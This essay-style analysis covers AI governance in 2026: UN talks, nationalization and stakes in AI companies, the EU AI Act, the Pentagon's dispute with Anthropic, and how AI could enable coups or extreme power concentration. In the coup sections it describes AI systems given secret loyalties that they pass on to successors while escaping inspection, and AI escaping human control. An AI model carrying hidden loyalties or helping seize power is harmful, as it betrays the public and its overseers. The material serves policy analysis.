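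World leaders called for pacing and coordination when they met at the UN later that month. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, welcomed this but wanted practical measures (Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*).

So far the UN has mainly created forums for discussing AI. It held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July, where a new scientific panel presented a preliminary report. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that Secretary-General Guterres also announced initiatives on child safety, funding, training for poorer countries and AI's environmental effects. None of these initiatives would limit how powerful AI becomes. Guterres is stepping down after ten years, so his successor will decide how hard to push for such limits.

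The UN has struggled even with a much narrower subject, autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed them there for 13 years, and more than 100 countries want a binding agreement. Mills's *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (2026) reports that the latest talks ended on 21 November 2026 with only a promise to work on a possible accord by 2028. The Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) calls for taking the issue elsewhere.

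A ban on superintelligence could begin outside the UN, since the MIRI draft needs only the United States and China to start. But the United States, like Russia and Israel, opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons. For the ban to work, the United States would have to accept far more intrusive rules, and Chinese inspectors in its data centres.

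## Government control of AI companies in 2025 and 2026

A government can control the AI companies on its own territory without a treaty. National control cannot stop a foreign company from building superintelligence, which is why some campaigners want an international ban. But national control could make domestic companies more careful and keep any of them from becoming more powerful than the state. It could also give one president or prime minister the means to stay in power permanently.

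### Ownership, federal stakes and European fines

Senator Bernie Sanders, who also wants to ban superintelligence, has proposed that the government own half of the large AI companies. Adam Thierer, who opposes the idea, discusses it in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Half-ownership would mainly reduce the concentration of wealth, because half the profits would go to the public rather than founders and investors. Its effect on safety would depend on how many votes came with the shares. Half the votes could be enough to block a reckless project, but technology founders often keep shares with extra votes, so the government might get less than half.

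*Gradual Disempowerment* warns that states have less reason to represent their citizens when most of their revenue comes from AI profits. Half-ownership would make a government more dependent on those profits. The government could instead pay them directly to citizens, as Alaska does with part of the income from its oil fund, though a later government could stop the payments.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, goes further than Sanders. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and thinks the "oligarchs" who control it can't be trusted. He cites Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models), who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Ackerman complains that outsiders can't tell whether such forecasts are sincere or meant to impress investors.

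Nationalization would let officials see what the companies are doing. It could also lower the risk of an accident, because public managers would have no domestic competitors and could take longer to test their systems, though they would still have foreign competitors.

Ackerman also attacks a bill that Anthropic drafted, which would let regulators block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. He treats the threshold as permission to harm up to 50 people, which is unfair because a threshold for one emergency power does not make smaller harms legal. But he has reason to be uneasy about a company drafting the rules that will bind it.

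Thierer cites reports that senior Trump administration officials held preliminary talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about a milder option, acquiring shares or sharing profits. When the government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, it got no seat on the board. A similar stake in an AI company might give officials better information, but it would do little for safety and would give them a reason to be lenient with the company. If a delay for safety tests cost a company $20 billion in profit, a government that owned 10% of it would lose $2 billion by ordering the delay, and one with Sanders's half share would lose $10 billion.

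The European Union relies on regulation instead. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The strictest duties apply mainly to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the most that MIRI's draft treaty would allow. Providers must test these models, reduce dangers such as loss of human control, and report serious incidents.

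The Act lowers the risk of accidents and misuse by making it costly to skip this work. A fine alone might not be enough, because a company with a turnover of €50 billion would owe at most €1.5 billion, which may be less than it would earn by releasing a model early. Losing access to the European market is a stronger threat, but a company could leave Europe and continue elsewhere. The Act also exempts systems that governments use only for defence or national security.

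| Form of control | Risk it would mainly lower | Mechanism | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-ownership | Concentration of wealth | The public receives half the profits and perhaps half the votes | The state depends less on its taxpayers |
| Nationalization | Accidents in a race; a company that outgrows the state | Public managers decide what to build and release | The head of government may control the only advanced AI |
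| Small federal stakes | Little by themselves | Officials get information and some influence | The government loses money when it restricts the company |
| EU enforcement | Unsafe models in Europe | Evaluations, sales restrictions and fines | Military systems are exempt |

### How a company could come to rival a state

No company earns as much as 1% of world GDP, according to 80,000 Hours, so none is close to matching a major country. Ajeya Cotra explains in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) how that might change quickly.

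She expects people to need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software companies already use AI to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Auditors may need it to detect fraud, and every army may eventually need it to defend against other armies' AI.

This dependence is less dangerous while several companies offer similar systems. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. But if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a few months could become a huge lead. If research went 20 times faster, a three-month lead would be worth five years of progress at the ordinary pace.

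Nobody else's AI could then keep the leading company's AI in check. Police and soldiers would have to use that company's systems, and if it had trained them to obey its chief executive, systems throughout the government would only appear to serve it. The company could also keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the American military.

A government that could inspect the company or take it over might prevent this, but only if it acted before the lead became decisive. Regulators could also try to keep several companies equally advanced. Cotra thinks this could raise the risk of AI itself taking over, because companies in a close race have less time to make their systems safe.

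Her argument depends on very fast progress. If a lead of a few months doesn't grow into a much larger advantage, rivals can catch up and governments have time to respond. One of her readers, Linch, thought it much more likely that the government would partly or fully nationalize AI companies, and that the executive branch would then control model releases and the details of what the systems are trained to value. He found that concerning too.

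### Competition, speech and what governments want

Thierer calls outright state ownership "hard" nationalization, and equity stakes or profit-sharing "soft" nationalization. He rejects both because they replace competition with political decisions. In a competitive market, many companies try different ideas and find out what works, whereas if the government owned part of the industry, officials would have to choose which companies and technical approaches to support. He prefers taxes or regulations that apply to everyone.

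Most of this argument concerns prosperity, which the inequality for net risk leaves out. But the argument also applies to safety if a state monopoly overlooks a protective technology that a rival would have developed. Operation Warp Speed succeeded partly because it paid six vaccine companies instead of relying on one. However, competition can push companies to release AI before it is safe, so an open market doesn't necessarily lower the risk.

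Thierer also thinks government control endangers free speech. Many people now ask chatbots about politics. If the government owned the chatbots, it could make them play down a scandal, and users might never notice. In the United States, the First Amendment makes it hard for officials to dictate what a private company publishes, but leaves them much more freedom over what the government itself says. Voters who don't hear about an abuse of power can't punish it, so this control would raise the risk of capture.

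Other critics worry that governments would control AI for the wrong purposes. Most of the harm from an existential catastrophe would fall on people in other countries and future generations, who cannot vote in the next election, while military rivalry gives leaders a reason to move fast. Governments regulated civilian nuclear power strictly while they raced to build nuclear weapons. They could likewise restrict chatbots while their armies developed far more dangerous systems, and Europe's AI Act would not prevent this because it exempts military uses.

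Politicians may also treat a warning about extinction as a warning about a more familiar problem. At a US Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that Altman had called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs. This example is weaker evidence now than it was then, because some politicians take the warning literally, as Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence shows.

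Supporters of regulation reply that armies will develop AI whether or not governments regulate companies. They also accept that rules often misfire, but think the danger is too great to leave unregulated. This argument is more convincing the greater the danger is. For example, a form of control might prevent a quarter of the risk from AI but add five percentage points through capture and mistakes. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 80%, the control removes 20 points and adds five, so it is clearly worth having. If the chance is 10%, it removes only 2.5 points and adds five, which makes the world less safe. Two people who both take the danger seriously could therefore disagree about whether to support the same regulation.

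### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic fought over who decides what the military may do with AI. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute based on a court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. The company refused on 26 February.

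On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems presented "a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. It acted under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing, which Congress had passed amid concern about foreign suppliers such as the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky.

Courts disagreed about whether the government could do this. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that continuing to build Claude into its systems,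 either itself or through contractors, would endanger national security.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the petition's claim that the ruling gives the head of the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argues that he did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three reversals are fairly weak evidence unless we know how many similar petitions the court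 refused.

Critics of the Pentagon think the government overrode a safeguard. The two uses Anthropic prohibited are among the most useful to a leader who wants to keep power illegally, since surveillance can find opponents and autonomous weapons can fire on them without relying on soldiers who might hesitate. If the Pentagon had only disliked the terms, it could have bought from another company. By labeling Anthropic a security risk, it gave other suppliers reason to fear refusing its demands. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic made this argument in its petition.

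The Pentagon's defenders think Anthropic, a private company, is claiming a veto over elected officials. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, emphasizes that the Pentagon does not have to depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. Anthropic is unelected, whereas voters can remove the president who commands the armed forces. The judges in the majority also accepted that the company's ability to influence how its models behave was a security risk. Someone who likes Anthropic's limits might still object to those of another supplier, which could, for example, refuse to help defend an ally that its owner disliked.

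The defenders are right that elected officials should decide how an army fights, but "any lawful use" protects people only as far as the law does, and the law leaves large gaps. The main American limit on autonomous weapons has been a Pentagon directive, which the head of the Pentagon can rewrite. Government agencies have also bought Americans' location data without a warrant. Contracts are a poor way to fill these gaps, because a rival supplier can win the business by dropping the restrictions. If Congress wrote the limits into law, neither a company nor the head of the Pentagon alone could remove them.

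### How AI could replace the people a ruler needs

Both uses that Anthropic prohibited could make a ruler less dependent on other people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, explains that rulers need people to fight, make arrests, collect taxes and run government offices, and that a ruler falls if enough of these people refuse. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, soldiers entered the parliament building, but lawmakers voted the decree down within hours. A commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag the lawmakers out.

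A leader whose AI systems could do this work would no longer need anyone's cooperation. That would remove resistance at home, which Caplan thinks helped end or soften past tyrannies. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could happen.

A head of government might openly demand that military AI obey him personally, perhaps claiming that an emergency requires it. Someone inside an AI company or a government might instead give AI systems a secret loyalty, so that they seem to serve the public until that person needs them. If these systems help build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on, and later inspectors might find nothing suspicious in the human staff's work. Or a few people might keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a coup, hack their opponents' computers or develop weapons that nobody else can match.

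Nationalizing the leading AI companies gives the head of government a better chance of demanding personal loyalty and keeping other people away from the best AI. But a chief executive has more freedom to build a secret loyalty into the AI if the government leaves the companies alone.

Democracy may end gradually. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* describes how an elected leader might use surveillance and law enforcement to weaken possible challengers one by one. Universal surveillance of the kind Bostrom describes would make this much easier. Officials may not realize they are helping, because approving one more monitoring programme is less obviously part of a takeover than ordering soldiers into parliament.

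### How likely a small group is to take control

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the LessWrong forum user nonplus (2026), estimates a roughly 23% chance that a group of fewer than 25 people will gain control of humanity's future. Forethought's newsletter published the estimate in November 2026.

The 23% figure assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. The overall risk is lower if either assumption is doubtful. For example, if superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving this century and alignment then has a 50% chance of being solved, the risk from this combination is about 9% (0.8 × 0.5 × 23%). If alignment fails, people may lose control to the AI itself, which is a different catastrophe.

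Most of the 23% comes from routes that involve a head of government. The two largest are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8%. nonplus explains that this is lower because a company's home government can notice its growing power and step in, and Forethought's note on world government gives a similar explanation.

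The 8% figure is low because states can check companies. It would rise if governments lost the ability to inspect a company or send in the police. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is some evidence that governments still have this power, since the US government punished a leading AI company within a week of the company's refusal.

But more control over companies could also help a head of government. At least 12 of the 23 points involve one, taking the smallest whole-number majority. Even if nationalization removed all 8 points from company leaders, the total would rise if it also increased the points from government routes by more than two-thirds, from 12 to over 20. That could happen if a president got direct command of the best AI, without having to persuade a company to cooperate. Federal stakes and profit-sharing could have a similar but smaller effect by making an alliance between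 a leader and a company more attractive to both.

Weak domestic companies are also a risk. If regulation slowed AI developers in democracies but not those in an autocracy, it would make the autocratic route more likely. Restrictions that take little time, such as inspections for secret loyalties, are safer in this respect than long delays.

These percentages are rough, with wide ranges. They come from gut feelings and from a simple model whose inputs are also gut feelings. The 23% is far above 80,000 Hours' rough estimate of a 0.3% chance of lasting totalitarianism over the next century, partly because of the two assumptions and partly because it covers more outcomes, since a small group could control the future without running a totalitarian state.

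A much larger group also worries about concentrated power. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, letting them revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. Those who rated "power centralization" gave it on average an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if organizations and governments did nothing new about AI risks, and an 11% chance with pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, only weapons and cyberattacks came up more often than power centralization.

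The survey counts an outcome as "catastrophic" if it causes more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or equivalent harm to something like democracy, which is a much lower bar than existential. Castillo and colleagues estimated that Covid-19 did about $1 trillion of harm a month, enough to meet the financial threshold roughly every three days. The category also includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so some experts may have been thinking of inequality instead of coups. An 18% chance by this standard is compatible with a far smaller chance of permanent tyranny.

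The experts surveyed seem to consider concentrated power harder to prevent than some other dangers. They expected precautions to cut the chance of catastrophe from competition between developers by more than half, from about 17% to 7%, but the chance from power centralization by only about two-fifths. One expert explained that the companies developing AI are often in the best position to benefit from it, which makes their power self-reinforcing. The experts also assigned governments and regulators, along with developers, a high responsibility for dealing with AI risks. They apparently don't think government action would be worse than the risks themselves, though the survey didn't ask them to compare nationalization with lighter rules.

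### Designs for control without capture

Giving other parts of the state equally good AI is one way to limit the danger from a head of government. Hadshar recommended this in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, arguing that people have been thinking about checks and balances for centuries. If only the executive had advanced AI, a legislative committee could not keep up with the decisions that AI made. With comparable AI, the committee could examine millions of surveillance records for signs that officials were targeting the opposition, and judges could test the government's evidence. This would help only if lawmakers and judges were willing to use what they found. The branches would also need AI from different suppliers, because a secret loyalty in one supplier's AI could otherwise compromise all of them at once.

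Another approach, which Cotra proposes, is to require companies to train their models to follow the law instead of the company's orders. Internal controls would make it difficult for a chief executive to secretly train the models to do otherwise, and an outside body would have to check that companies comply. The same rule could apply to military AI, so that it would refuse a president's unlawful orders.

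The "any lawful use" language in the Pentagon's contracts removes the supplier's limits but doesn't make the AI refuse anything. A law-following system would also remove the company's veto, but it would prevent some abuses by refusing illegal orders. It would be a weaker check than human soldiers, because soldiers can also refuse orders that are legal but clearly wrong, and a leader who controlled the legislature could change the law. 80,000 Hours discusses further safeguards, such as inspecting systems for secret loyalties and requiring several people to authorize what military AI does.

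Cotra would also require companies to sell any model they use internally. Rivals and the government could then buy the same system, so no company could build up a secret lead. But terrorists could buy it too, and 80,000 Hours warns about the risk of spreading powerful capabilities widely. Selling only to vetted buyers, such as legislatures, courts and security researchers, would keep much of the benefit at a lower risk, but someone would have to decide who qualifies.

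Power can also be divided between countries. Forethought prefers a government-led AGI project to a private one, but only as part of the temporary consortium of democracies it proposes. This condition is important if heads of government are the greatest danger, because a project run by one president would increase that danger.

Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier look for a similar balance inside a single country in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025). They start from Acemoglu and Robinson's idea that liberty survives in a narrow corridor where the state and society are both strong. AGI could push a country out of this corridor on either side. It could give the state such powerful surveillance and enforcement that society can no longer resist, or it could make companies and other private groups so capable that the state loses its legitimacy and can no longer govern them.

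Bullock, Hammond and Krier are especially interested in officials' ordinary decisions, such as whether to grant a permit or open an investigation. Automating these decisions could make the state fairer and more competent, but it would remove officials' discretion to refuse or make exceptions. They favour technical safeguards, rules that adapt as AI improves, and institutions in which people keep meaningful oversight. This oversight takes time and money, and a government that fears a faster rival will be tempted to remove it. A leader whose officials get in his way will be tempted to do the same.
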